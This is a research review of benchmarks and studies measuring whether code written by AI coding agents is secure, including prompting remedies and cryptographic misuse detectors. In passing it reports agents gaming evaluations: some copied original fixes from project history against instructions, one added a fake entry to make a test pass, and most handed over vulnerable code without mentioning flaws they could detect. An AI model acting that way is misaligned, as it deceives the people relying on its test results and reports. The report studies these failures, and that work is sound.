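| Path and file handling | Keep users' files and file names within permitted limits | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
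| Injection | Stop users' text from running as commands or code | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Stop a file from choosing which objects the program creates | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check what each user may do | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Reject malformed or excessive input | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch things that the user should not reach through the server | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
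| Information exposure | Keep private data out of replies, logs and reports | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two rates come from few cases. The 0.7% is a single success in 144 attempts, and the 2.4% is three in 126.

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to what a programmer can see in the code. In one memory-safety task, the program had to follow a possibly empty list of references in an image file. Five of the six models checked for an empty list, as careful programmers do when they write a loop. The families at the bottom depend on unstated policies, such as which data a report may contain. A model has to infer these policies from how people will use the program.

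An information-exposure task shows how hard it can be to infer a security requirement that the description omits. The models had to write missing code for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The code defined two settings, a key and its password, but the description didn't say how the program should label them in its output. All six models labelled them like the neighbouring settings, so the password appeared in diagnostic messages and in reports that syft's users publish. Fable 5 checked that the settings appeared in the report and treated this as a sign that the program worked.

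In a request-forgery task, the program had to read a file from a user-supplied address. It should have refused any file outside one folder, but no model wrote that restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only with files inside the permitted folder, so its tests could not have revealed the problem. Request forgery and information exposure still ranked near the bottom when the researchers added a general reminder about security.

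The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. In code injection, a user's text runs as part of the program. Programmers can write a defence where the text arrives, but the models avoided this flaw in only 4.9% of attempts, a figure that isn't visible in the average for the whole injection family. The YAML restriction is also in the library's manual and doesn't depend on local policy. Some of these failures probably come from using a familiar but unsafe function, and would persist even if every request spelled out its policies.

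The invoice problem described earlier, in which one customer can open another's records, is an access control vulnerability. Across the seven vulnerabilities of this type, 98.4% of attempts produced a working program, but only 19.8% produced one that was also secure.

### Flaws copied from surrounding code

In the syft task, the models followed patterns in neighbouring code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a November 2026 study by ETH Zurich researchers, measured how such patterns affect agents by giving them the same tasks in different versions of a project.

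One experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Each agent had to fill in a piece of code that had once contained a memory error. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. The researchers then compiled the finished project and ran an input known to trigger the original error.

All five agents did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of programs that compiled and resisted the known input fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The researchers had chosen tasks with a close pattern to copy, so the effect would probably be smaller on an average task.

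The effect was much smaller when the agent had no need to read the other code. In a second experiment, three agents each wrote 96 web applications, sometimes in a project that already held unrelated applications. On average, insecure existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points compared with working alone, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The existing applications mattered mainly when the new application could have the same types of flaws. Some of the largest increases were in poorly protected credentials, such as passwords stored as plain text or with a weak hash.

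Instructions about existing code changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed the gap for every agent, but the secure version still gave better results each time. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. It apparently made agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good patterns from bad ones.

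The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When the researchers asked three agents to review their own vulnerable programs for bugs, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But the agents had rarely mentioned a possible problem when they first handed over the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and three of the five agents never did. The researchers asked for reviews only of code they knew was vulnerable, so the 69.9% doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

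When the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Models can be wrong about their own reasons, but this explanation is consistent with the experiment, which changed only the surrounding code. The researchers worry that later agents will copy these flaws in turn. This is plausible, but they tested only a single step of that process. They also didn't compare the agents with human programmers, who copy insecure code too, as the Stack Overflow studies found.

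### SusVibes and its rising scores

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* to build SusVibes, which they first released in December 2025. They searched more than 20,000 security fixes in open-source projects for suitable Python cases. For each case, they took the version just before the fix, deleted the whole affected feature and had a language model write a request for it. The current version of the benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. On average, a solution is 175 lines long and the project it belongs to has 236,000 lines.

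Claude Sonnet 4, running in the open-source agent SWE-agent, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share in the study. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same agent, had the highest share of code that was both, at 12.9%. The requests didn't include anything about security, but the researchers also gave the agents a brief general reminder to consider it, so these results don't show how agents perform without any security advice.

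Later models have done much better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, reran some of the original experiments on the benchmark's 200-task first version and got broadly similar scores. It then began testing commercial agents. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), and a September post by Endor Labs.

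| Agent and model | Month in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | March | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Cursor with Claude Fable 5 | June | 72.6% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% |

The secure share of working programs rose from about 13% with Sonnet 4 to 43% with Fable 5.1, both running in Claude Code, though more than half of Fable 5.1's working programs still failed a security test. These later results contradict the conclusion of *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, April 2026) that agents were getting much better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. That conclusion was fair at the time, when the best joint score was 17.3%.

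Small differences on this leaderboard deserve little weight. Some agents copied the original fix from a project's stored history, against instructions, and the company discarded those results. It has also revised old scores. The joint rate for GPT-5.4's March run was 17.3% in April and 21.8% in June. Scores also depend on the agent software. Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor, but its score in Claude Code must have been about 19%, since Endor Labs says that Fable 5.1 nearly doubled it.

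*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates what a mixture of secure and insecure programs costs a buyer. Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each, but the same run created about $7,800 of review work, because nobody could tell which solutions were secure without reading them all. Endor Labs has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because a buyer has no hidden security tests to identify the secure programs.

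### SecureVibeBench and BaxBench

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to put agents in the position of the programmer who first introduced a security flaw. The version just before a fix may be years newer than the flaw, so the researchers looked for the change that had introduced it. They confirmed each change by running an input that triggered the flaw after the change but not before. From 4,993 vulnerabilities, they produced 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, all involving memory safety.

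The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 46.7% of the tasks and working, secure code for 23.8%. To count as secure, a program had to withstand the known input and raise no new warnings from a static analysis tool. The researchers checked 120 flagged programs by hand and found that about half were harmless, so the warning rule rejected some sound code. The rule had little effect on the totals, because only 4.9% of all results failed due to warnings alone.

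In BaxBench, which Vero, Mündler and colleagues released in February 2025, the model writes the whole server side of a web application from a description, with no existing project to work in. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *MACGEN* that the benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and that its security tests attack the running server. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original study, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. According to *BaxBench*, on average around half of each model's correct programs were insecure. The models mostly wrote code directly, without an agent's tools, so the result is better evidence about first drafts than about code that an agent has tested.

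### Why the scores differ

A joint pass rate is the product of two other rates:

joint pass rate = share of programs that work × share of working programs that are secure

Two benchmarks can therefore give similar joint rates for different reasons. The table also includes a result from Yu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on the 119 short tasks in Peng and colleagues' CWEval benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Works | Secure share of working programs | Works and is secure |
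|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 80.7% | 63% | 50.4% |
| SecureVibeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 51% | 23.8% |
| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 21% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes tasks run by Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 43% | 37.4% |
| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 28% | 25.1% |

SecureVibeBench and LSCBench have nearly the same best joint rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure. In SecureVibeBench, more than half of the programs didn't work, and about half of the working ones were secure. In LSCBench, almost all of the programs worked, but most were vulnerable. A user is more likely to notice that a program doesn't work than that it is vulnerable. The table is not evidence that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, writes safer code than Fable 5.

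Task size partly explains such differences. CWEval's solutions average about 10 lines, while the code missing from LSCBench's tasks averages 155, 1,782 or 4,120 lines, depending on task size. But size seems to affect function more than security. From LSCBench's smallest tasks to its largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's functional rate fell steadily from 84.0% to 61.3%. The secure share of its working programs was 27% for the smallest tasks, 20% for the middle size and 26% for the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% for the smallest tasks to 30.7% for the largest. Wu and colleagues describe the joint rate as flat or rising for every model, but in their figures it falls for three of the six, mostly because fewer programs worked.

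They suggest that an agent with more code to write can choose its own design, while one that fills a small gap tends to follow the structure of the vulnerable original. That agrees with the ETH Zurich experiments on copying.

The choice of cases probably matters more. For the public vulnerabilities in LSCBench, the researchers ranked candidates by project size and by how many files and lines the original fix changed, then took the hardest ones in each language. They also included many types of weakness. A benchmark with more memory errors and fewer information leaks would have given the same models higher scores. The number of security tests matters too, because a program must pass all of them. LSCBench has an average of 6.8 per task, and SusVibes has 3.5.

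Every task in SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and LSCBench is built around a known flaw in human-written code, so the original human code would score zero on all three. A joint rate of 25% therefore can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. Chen and colleagues present SecureVibeBench as a fair way to compare the two, but it only measures how often agents avoid mistakes that people are known to have made. A fair comparison would need tasks that weren't chosen because a person had failed at them.

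When a task comes from a public project, the model may also have seen the vulnerable code in training. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model in LSCBench and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. This would happen less often with new software with no public original.

None of these rates estimates the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. If one request in fifty involved a decision as risky as those in LSCBench, and agents got three quarters of those decisions wrong, 1.5% of all requests would produce a vulnerability of this kind. The real frequency of such requests is unknown, and it surely differs between programs that sort photos and programs that handle payments.

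Very little of this evidence concerns cryptography. None of LSCBench's 24 weakness types covers predictable keys, repeated nonces or missing MACs. SecureVibeBench draws on collections that include OpenSSL, but it tests for memory errors, and a program can have a predictable key without having any memory errors. SusVibes has a category for cryptographic failures, in which the Kimi K2 model did comparatively well.

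One SusVibes task involves a timing leak in the web framework Django. The agent had to write the function that checks a password against its stored hash. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version runs a dummy check so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude Sonnet 4's version correctly rejected these logins, but it skipped the dummy check and replied faster than it would for a username that didn't exist, which could help an attacker find real accounts.

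## Does asking for secure code close the gap?

The requests given to agents in LSCBench didn't mention security, so an obvious remedy is to ask for it. Researchers have tried adding anything from a single word to a description of the exact check a program needs. A plain request for secure code usually helps a little and sometimes a lot. Most of the largest gains require someone to know beforehand what could go wrong, and with some of them the code works less often.

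### General reminders

Wu and colleagues reran four of their six agents on all 450 tasks, adding one sentence to each request. The sentence asked for code that would meet the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works, with reminder | Change (points) | Works and is secure, with reminder | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | −1.5 | 46.2% | +21.5 |
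| GLM 5.3 | 87.6% | +0.5 | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | +2.5 | 37.6% | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | −3.2 | 19.1% | +1.1 |

The one-sentence request for secure code produced a large gain in security for three of the agents, with almost no loss of function. But even GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to write working, secure code for more than half of the tasks.

In the deserialization tasks, such as the import service that loaded harmful YAML files, the models must often have known the safe method and not used it. The three stronger agents reached a joint pass rate of about 50% with the reminder, while the six models had averaged 19% without it. The reminder mentions no library, so it can't have taught the models that the library has a restricted mode. A lack of secure coding knowledge, which Wu and colleagues suggest persists even with the reminder, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

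Reminding agents to write secure code hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery, because the word "secure" doesn't specify which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

Lu and colleagues told the two models they tested on cryptographic code to always write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms and modes. This general instruction again helped the stronger model more. The misuse rate fell by 18.9 points for GPT-5.5, to 17.7%, but by only 5.2 points for Llama 3.3, to 53.3%.

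A reminder may also prompt an agent to do the wrong security work. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents sometimes take generic precautions that miss the vulnerability. Secure programs more often came from agents that addressed the relevant vulnerability in their planning, coding and testing.

### More specific requests

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of security advice on the same short Python tasks. It ran three coding agents, all using the model Qwen3.6, and counted programs that passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. Some of the advice came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

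| Added to the request | Working but vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the OWASP principles relevant to the flaw | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| What this particular program must check | 6.9% |
| A description of the correct fix | 8.1% |

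The first three kinds of advice made no measurable difference. OWASP's principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 tasks, but were too general for the agents to apply. The rewritten principle specified the kind of code it applied to and what had to be true of that code, and using it led to little loss of working code. The study is small, and its tasks test for types of flaw that all three agents had already failed to avoid elsewhere, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages.

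CIPHER's results seem to contradict this pattern. Its secure prompts included fairly specific requirements, such as authenticated encryption, unique nonces and certificate checks. Yet the share of programs with at least one flaw fell only from 74.2% to 71.7% across the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, from 85.7% to 78.5%, and two models did slightly worse than with the neutral prompts.

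Manolov and colleagues' tentative explanation is that models fix the flaw a prompt names and leave others. Each CIPHER task targets one flaw, so they measured how often that flaw appeared. They report that the secure prompts often discouraged it while other weaknesses remained. However, they compared the secure prompts with ones that deliberately encouraged the flaw. That encouragement may account for some of the difference, so the comparison can't show how much the secure prompts improved on neutral ones.

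The published averages support part of the explanation. Flawed programs averaged about 1.5 flaws across all three kinds of prompt, so more than half had only one. If that one had usually been the targeted flaw, and secure prompts had reliably removed it, the overall rate would have fallen much further. Either the models seldom made the targeted mistake, or they made others instead. CIPHER's strict labels also limit any improvement, because a prompt about nonces won't stop a program from keeping a password in memory too long.

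The login study by Singh and colleagues allows a more direct check. They tried a plain prompt, one that added only the word "secure", and one that also included a long summary of the US government's NIST identity guidelines. In a final stage, the assistants reviewed their earlier code against that summary, listed what was missing and revised the program. The summary covered limits on password guessing and idle sessions, but not tokens that protect against forged requests or the content security policy, a header that restricts which scripts browsers may run. The table shows how many of the five assistants' programs had each protection.

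| Protection | In the NIST summary? | Plain prompt | "Secure" | NIST summary | Review and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account lockout | Yes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Time limit for idle sessions | Yes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Protection against forged requests | No | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Content security policy | No | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After the review, every program had the two protections that the summary called for. The other two protections also became more common, so specific advice can carry over to related problems, but one was still missing from two programs and the other from three. With one program per cell, a difference of one program means little. Singh and colleagues published no functional scores, so the review may have broken functionality without the table showing it.

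### Descriptions and examples of misuse

Lu and colleagues also gave their models reference material. For each task, a search program picked the five most relevant passages from one of four collections and added them to the request.

| Material | GPT-5.5, misuse rate | GPT-5.5, valid with no detected misuse | Llama 3.3, misuse rate | Llama 3.3, valid with no detected misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
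| None | 36.6% | 59.8% | 58.5% | 37.4% |
| Library documentation | 23.1% | 75.6% | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 85.6% | 39.4% | 48.4% |
| Secure code examples | 10.5% | 89.5% | 21.4% | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of misuse | 0% | 94.1% | 29.5% | 60.0% |

When given the descriptions of misuse, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs, and the reviewer found no misuse in any of them. But the collection had only 13 descriptions, each with advice on how to avoid the mistake. The researchers took them from the same list of misuses they used to score the programs, so the model had in effect seen the relevant scoring criteria.

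The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a precise list of prohibitions. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the model may still make mistakes that aren't on the list. Encryption without a MAC is one of these. The list worked much less well for Llama 3.3, which still misused the libraries in 29.5% of its valid programs.

The code examples are a fairer test because the researchers hadn't written them for these tasks, although they had screened them for the same misuses. With the examples, every GPT-5.5 program was valid and the misuse rate was 10.5%. That is still a large improvement, and a developer could plausibly collect such examples for the libraries their company uses.

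The marking-scheme problem also affects *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared three prompting methods with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and found fine-tuning by far the most effective. But the training examples were secure completions of the same ten unfinished programs used in the test. The paper also found that some fixes created new weaknesses, often in code the model had added to check users' input.

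### Writing the tests before the code

Al Mamun and Uddin tried to supply the missing knowledge automatically. Their system, SecGent, which Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe, works in four steps:

1. A language model imagines an insecure version of the requested program, and SecGent uses this to search 944 CWE entries for the five most relevant.
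2. A testing agent reads the request and these entries, then writes one functional test and one security test.
3. A coding agent reads the same material and writes the program without seeing the tests.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent gets up to two attempts at a repair. SecGent keeps a repair only if it makes a failed test pass without making a passed test fail.

The first step matters because requests rarely use security terms. Searching with the request's own words put the right weakness among the top five results for 47.1% of tasks, compared with 89.1% for SecGent's method. Writing the tests before the code also prevents the testing agent from just confirming what the code already does.

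On CWEval's 119 short tasks, SecGent raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's joint pass rate from 81.2% to 92.1%. Most of that gain came before any repair, since the rate was already 89.4% without feedback from the tests. Across all five models in the study, 71 repairs turned a failing program into one that passed CWEval's own tests for both function and security. In 66 of those cases the original program hadn't worked, so the repairs mainly fixed functionality.

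The generated tests were sometimes wrong, and 11 repairs spoiled programs that had been both working and secure. In one case, the program had to list a directory's contents, but the test also required the directory's own name in the list. The agent added a fake entry to make the test pass.

An agent that fixes a vulnerability may still introduce the same type of flaw in its next program. In the study by Guo and colleagues, agents fixed 85.7% of vulnerabilities after seeing the security tests they had failed. In a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen that flaw. None had saved a note about it, although their memory features were on. When the researchers asked for a note, it helped with variants of the same task but did not measurably help with other tasks that risked the same type of flaw.

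PRECEPT, the team's own system, keeps a written set of principles and revises them after each failure. On new kinds of task, it raised the share of working code that was secure from about 80% to over 97%. But it learns from failed security tests, so someone must already have thought of the attacks those tests check for.

### When a security request breaks the program

Al Mamun and Uddin also ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the CWEval tasks, five times each. They asked it in one prompt to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and in the other to write code that was functional and secure.

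| | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, asked for function | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, asked for function and security | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Asking for security barely improved the joint pass rate, but the programs that failed were different. The next table breaks down the results of four experiments before and after the researchers added security to the request. The last row comes from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), in which a model received written security requirements for BaxBench tasks. The counts in that row were calculated from the published percentages.

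| Experiment | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reminder (450 attempts) | 111 → 208 | 290 → 186 | 49 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reminder (450) | 81 → 86 | 250 → 231 | 119 → 133 |
| Claude Code, security prompt (240) | 208 → 211 | 18 → 2 | 14 → 27 |
| BaxBench, written requirements (28) | 17 → 18 | 9 → 3 | 2 → 7 |

In the last two experiments, asking for secure code removed most of the working but insecure programs, and the number of programs that didn't work rose by nearly as much. Broken programs are easier to notice than insecure ones, so this result is better than the joint rate suggests, but the failures are still a drawback and aren't always obvious.

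One CWEval task is to write a function that stores a user's value in a web header, where a hidden line break would let an attacker add other headers. Without security advice, the model Qwen3-Coder wrote code that didn't check for line breaks. When given CWE descriptions, it added the check, but in four of five attempts the code also rejected ordinary lists of languages that browsers send. The code still accepted a single language, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem.

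Zhao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in SusVibes. They either asked agents to identify the likely weakness or told them its CWE type. Both methods improved security, but the share of working programs fell by about seven percentage points.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they count. LSCBench tests for one known vulnerability per task, so an agent that avoids it succeeds, while CIPHER fails a program for any of 58 flaws. Neither CIPHER nor Lu and colleagues ran the programs, so they would have missed cases where a defence rejected valid input. The results also depend on the models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol gained far more from a vague sentence asking for secure code than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and CIPHER tested older and often much smaller models.

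### What a user has to know

The LSCBench results suggest that users of strong agents should add the word "secure" to their requests, which anyone can do. But the advice that worked best in the study by Guo and colleagues had to be written by someone who knew the vulnerability in that particular program. The researchers included it only as a reference point and considered it impractical for everyday use.

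For cryptography, a user can come fairly close to closing the gap by including public rules in the request. A request for file encryption can ask for authenticated encryption, a fresh nonce for each message, and a securely generated key that never appears in the source code. A company can write these rules once and reuse them. Users who don't know the rules can have a system such as SecGent look up the relevant weaknesses, though SecGent has been tested only on short tasks.

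Unstated policies are harder to ask for. To make a useful request in the syft task, the user would have had to tell the agent to keep the key's password out of the reports. That would have required knowing that the setting held a secret and that the program copied its settings into reports, and a user who knew both would already have found the flaw.

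## Which evaluations can detect the missing properties?

Someone who doesn't know the rules for secure code can still run an analysis tool on it, ask another model to review it, or pay a tester to attack it. Each method can detect only some of the missing properties. Published accuracy figures depend heavily on which programs the researchers used to test the method.

### Rules for calling a library

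CryptoGuard, the static analysis tool that Mousavi and colleagues ran on GPT-4's Java programs, looks for 16 known mistakes. Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues explain in *CryptoGuard* (2018) how the tool finds a hard-coded key. It starts at the call that sets up the key and works backwards through every statement that could have affected the key's value. If it finds that the value comes from text written directly in the code, it raises an alert.

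The trail also includes many harmless constants. A program might convert its key to bytes using "UTF-8", a standard text encoding, and a simple tool would report "UTF-8" as the key. Or the program might look up its key in a settings file under the name "pass.key", which is only a label. Rahaman and colleagues wrote five rules for ignoring such constants. In 46 open-source Apache projects, the rules removed 76% of the alerts from the checks that look for constants, and a manual review found that all the removed alerts were false.

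Manual review confirmed 1,277 of the 1,295 CryptoGuard alerts that remained across all the checks, a *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct) of 98.6%. Precision doesn't measure how many mistakes the tool missed, and a "correct" alert means only that the code broke a rule. CryptoGuard finds weak random generators by searching for their names, and all 142 of those alerts counted as correct. None of its 16 rules requires a MAC or concerns running time.

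CogniCrypt works the other way round, from descriptions of correct use. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2017), in *CrySL*, introduced a language in which cryptographers describe how to use each part of a library, and CogniCrypt reports any departure from the description. A shortened version of the rule for Java's key generator has these requirements:

- The program chooses an algorithm, may then set options, and finally generates the key, in that order.
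- The algorithm is AES or Blowfish.
- An AES key has 128, 192 or 256 bits.

CogniCrypt marks a key made this way, and the rule for encryption accepts only marked keys. A key written into the source code has no mark, so CogniCrypt reports it even though no rule mentions such keys. The approach can therefore catch mistakes that nobody has listed, but it can also flag sound code that the rule's author didn't foresee. Experts also disagree about what to allow. For example, the rule above permits Blowfish, an old cipher that CryptoGuard reports as insecure.

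### Results on shared test programs

CryptoAPI-Bench is a collection of small Java programs, most of which contain a deliberate cryptographic mistake. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Masood and Martin (2024) ran several detectors on it and on the cryptographic part of a larger collection from OWASP.

| Detector | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI-Bench: correct programs flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: correct programs flagged (of 498) |
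|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code, a commercial tool | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a language model | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |

CryptoGuard was the best of these detectors at distinguishing misuse from correct use. It found 83% of the misuses in CryptoAPI-Bench but reportedly only 49% in another collection. One possible reason is that CryptoGuard's developers also created CryptoAPI-Bench and had the same kinds of mistakes in mind for both. *CamBench* (2022) proposed a new benchmark because the field still had no standard one for comparing detectors fairly.

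The collections have other limits. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) points out that CryptoAPI-Bench's programs are small by design, so they don't test how well a tool handles a large project. Studies also use different versions of CryptoAPI-Bench. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (2024) describes 171 programs, while Masood and Martin used 181 and found labels for programs that were missing from the collection. The OWASP collection labelled AES in ECB mode as secure until someone reported the error in March 2020.

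### Why detectors miss known mistakes

*Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (Ami, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that last error and describes a more demanding test called MASC. It adapts *mutation testing*, in which a tester plants faults in a program to see whether a checking method finds them. The researchers collected 105 kinds of misuse from 20 years of publications, wrote many of them in several equivalent ways, and inserted the results into real Java and Android programs. They then ran nine detectors on them.

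On average, each detector missed 7,540 of the planted faults. That number isn't a miss rate for ordinary code, because many faults were variants of one another and some imitated a programmer trying to get past the tool. The researchers examined 350 of the misses and traced them to 19 flaws in the detectors. In each case, the detector's documentation listed the misuse as covered.

Detectors usually missed a mistake because they recognised one way of writing it but not another with the same effect. Counting each detector flaw once for every detector that had it gives 76 cases, and in 31 of them the detector missed even the plainest version of the misuse. The researchers found code similar to several of the missed examples in popular open-source projects, so honest programmers can write it too. Some of the detectors' designers might reasonably say that they never meant to catch programmers who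 hide mistakes, but that would not justify missing code like this.

A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that the code is secure, especially if a language model wrote it, because the code may contain a familiar mistake written in an unfamiliar way. MASC helps by showing tool developers what their tools miss. CryptoGuard's developers accepted three fixes from the MASC team.

### Four tools for Go and two for Rust

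Detectors also give different results on real code. Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four tools on 328 open-source projects in Go, a language common in server software. The tools flagged 6,152 different lines, but only 1.3% of those lines were flagged by all four.

The tools disagree partly because each checks for only some of the 14 kinds of misuse in the study, from 4 to 13 depending on the tool. They also differ on mistakes that all of them are supposed to detect. For weak random generators, Gosec raised 2,517 alerts, Snyk Code 17, CodeQL 14 and Gopher none. Gosec reports every call to an ordinary generator, including harmless ones. CodeQL reports a call only if it can trace the random value into a cryptographic function, so it can miss a password-reset code that never passes through one.

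Nobody knew the true number of mistakes in these projects, so the study can't give accuracy rates. Small samples suggest that an alert is probably real when the tools agree on it. The researchers checked five lines about encrypted connections that all four tools had flagged, and all five alerts were correct. Of five that only Gosec had flagged, three were false alarms. But requiring agreement would discard most of the alerts, including some correct ones. Gopher failed to run on 75 of the projects and CodeQL on 27, and a developer who looked only at the list of alerts might mistake a failed run for a clean one.

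CodeQL did worse on the AI-written Rust programs. Elsayed and colleagues ran 38 of its security checks on the 56 programs that compiled and got two alerts, both false and both in the same program. That program initialized a nonce to 12 zeros and then overwrote them with secure random bytes, which is normal practice in Rust. CodeQL flagged the zeros without accounting for the overwrite. It raised no alert for the program that reused a nonce or the one with a hard-coded key.

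The researchers' own analyser found both of those flaws. It has nine rules written for this kind of code, and it checks whether a program overwrites a constant with random bytes before using it. The researchers translated 20 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench into Rust to measure the analyser's accuracy.

| Kind of program | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random values | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed nonces or initialization vectors | 6 | 4 |
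| Hard-coded keys | 6 | 4 |
| Correct use | 2 | 0 |

The analyser found 14 of the 18 misuses, or 78%. The four it missed involved constants that reached the cryptographic call indirectly. Two correct programs are far too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, though the researchers also confirmed every alert on the 56 programs by hand. They don't report a similar search for flaws the analyser missed, so the true number of critical flaws could be higher than the two it found.

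### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review code without a separate rule for every way of writing a mistake. Masood and Martin gave GPT-4o-mini 30 of MASC's test programs. It recognised all 29 misuses but also wrongly flagged the one correct program.

GPT-4o-mini in fact flagged every correct program in all three collections. Masood and Martin still rank it first on CryptoAPI-Bench, because they use the F-score, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of misuses that a detector finds:

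F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o-mini has an F-score of 87.6% and CryptoGuard has one of 84.8%. A program that printed "misuse" for every file without reading it would score higher than both, because about four fifths of the test programs contain a misuse. It would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 79.6% and an F-score of 88.6%. On the OWASP collection, where about half the programs contain a misuse, GPT-4o-mini's F-score falls to 65.7%.

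Masood and Martin suggest that the model treated general advice as a sign of misuse. They argue that recall matters more than precision in security because a missed flaw can do more harm than a false alarm. That is often true, but a reviewer that flags everything can't help a developer decide what to fix. *Beyond Rules* (Masood and Martin, 2025), a later version of the study, added Llama and Claude models and still reported that GPT-4o-mini beat the static tools on CryptoAPI-Bench.

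The model was small and dates from July 2024. The task also matters, since experts confirmed about 87% of the flaws that GPT-4o reported in CIPHER's programs.

Combining a language model with static analysis has given better results. *CRYPTBARA* (Cho, Yu and Woo) describes a system for Python that traces where each key or setting comes from and which functions use it, then gives a language model the code, this information and a set of security rules. In one example, the code prompts the user for a key but uses "default key" if the user enters nothing. A tool that traces values may miss the danger in this fallback, but a language model can often identify the fallback's purpose from the code.

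| Test collection | CRYPTBARA's F-score | Best earlier tool's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| PyCryptoBench | 95.4% | 73.7% |
| Mistakes that real projects had repaired | 84.0% | 70.6% |

The researchers assembled the second collection themselves, so an independent test would be useful. One of the system's 11 rules requires a MAC or an authenticated mode, and CryptoGuard has no such rule. The system detected 172 misuses in popular Python projects. The researchers reported 22 of them, and when the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed four and were discussing 11.

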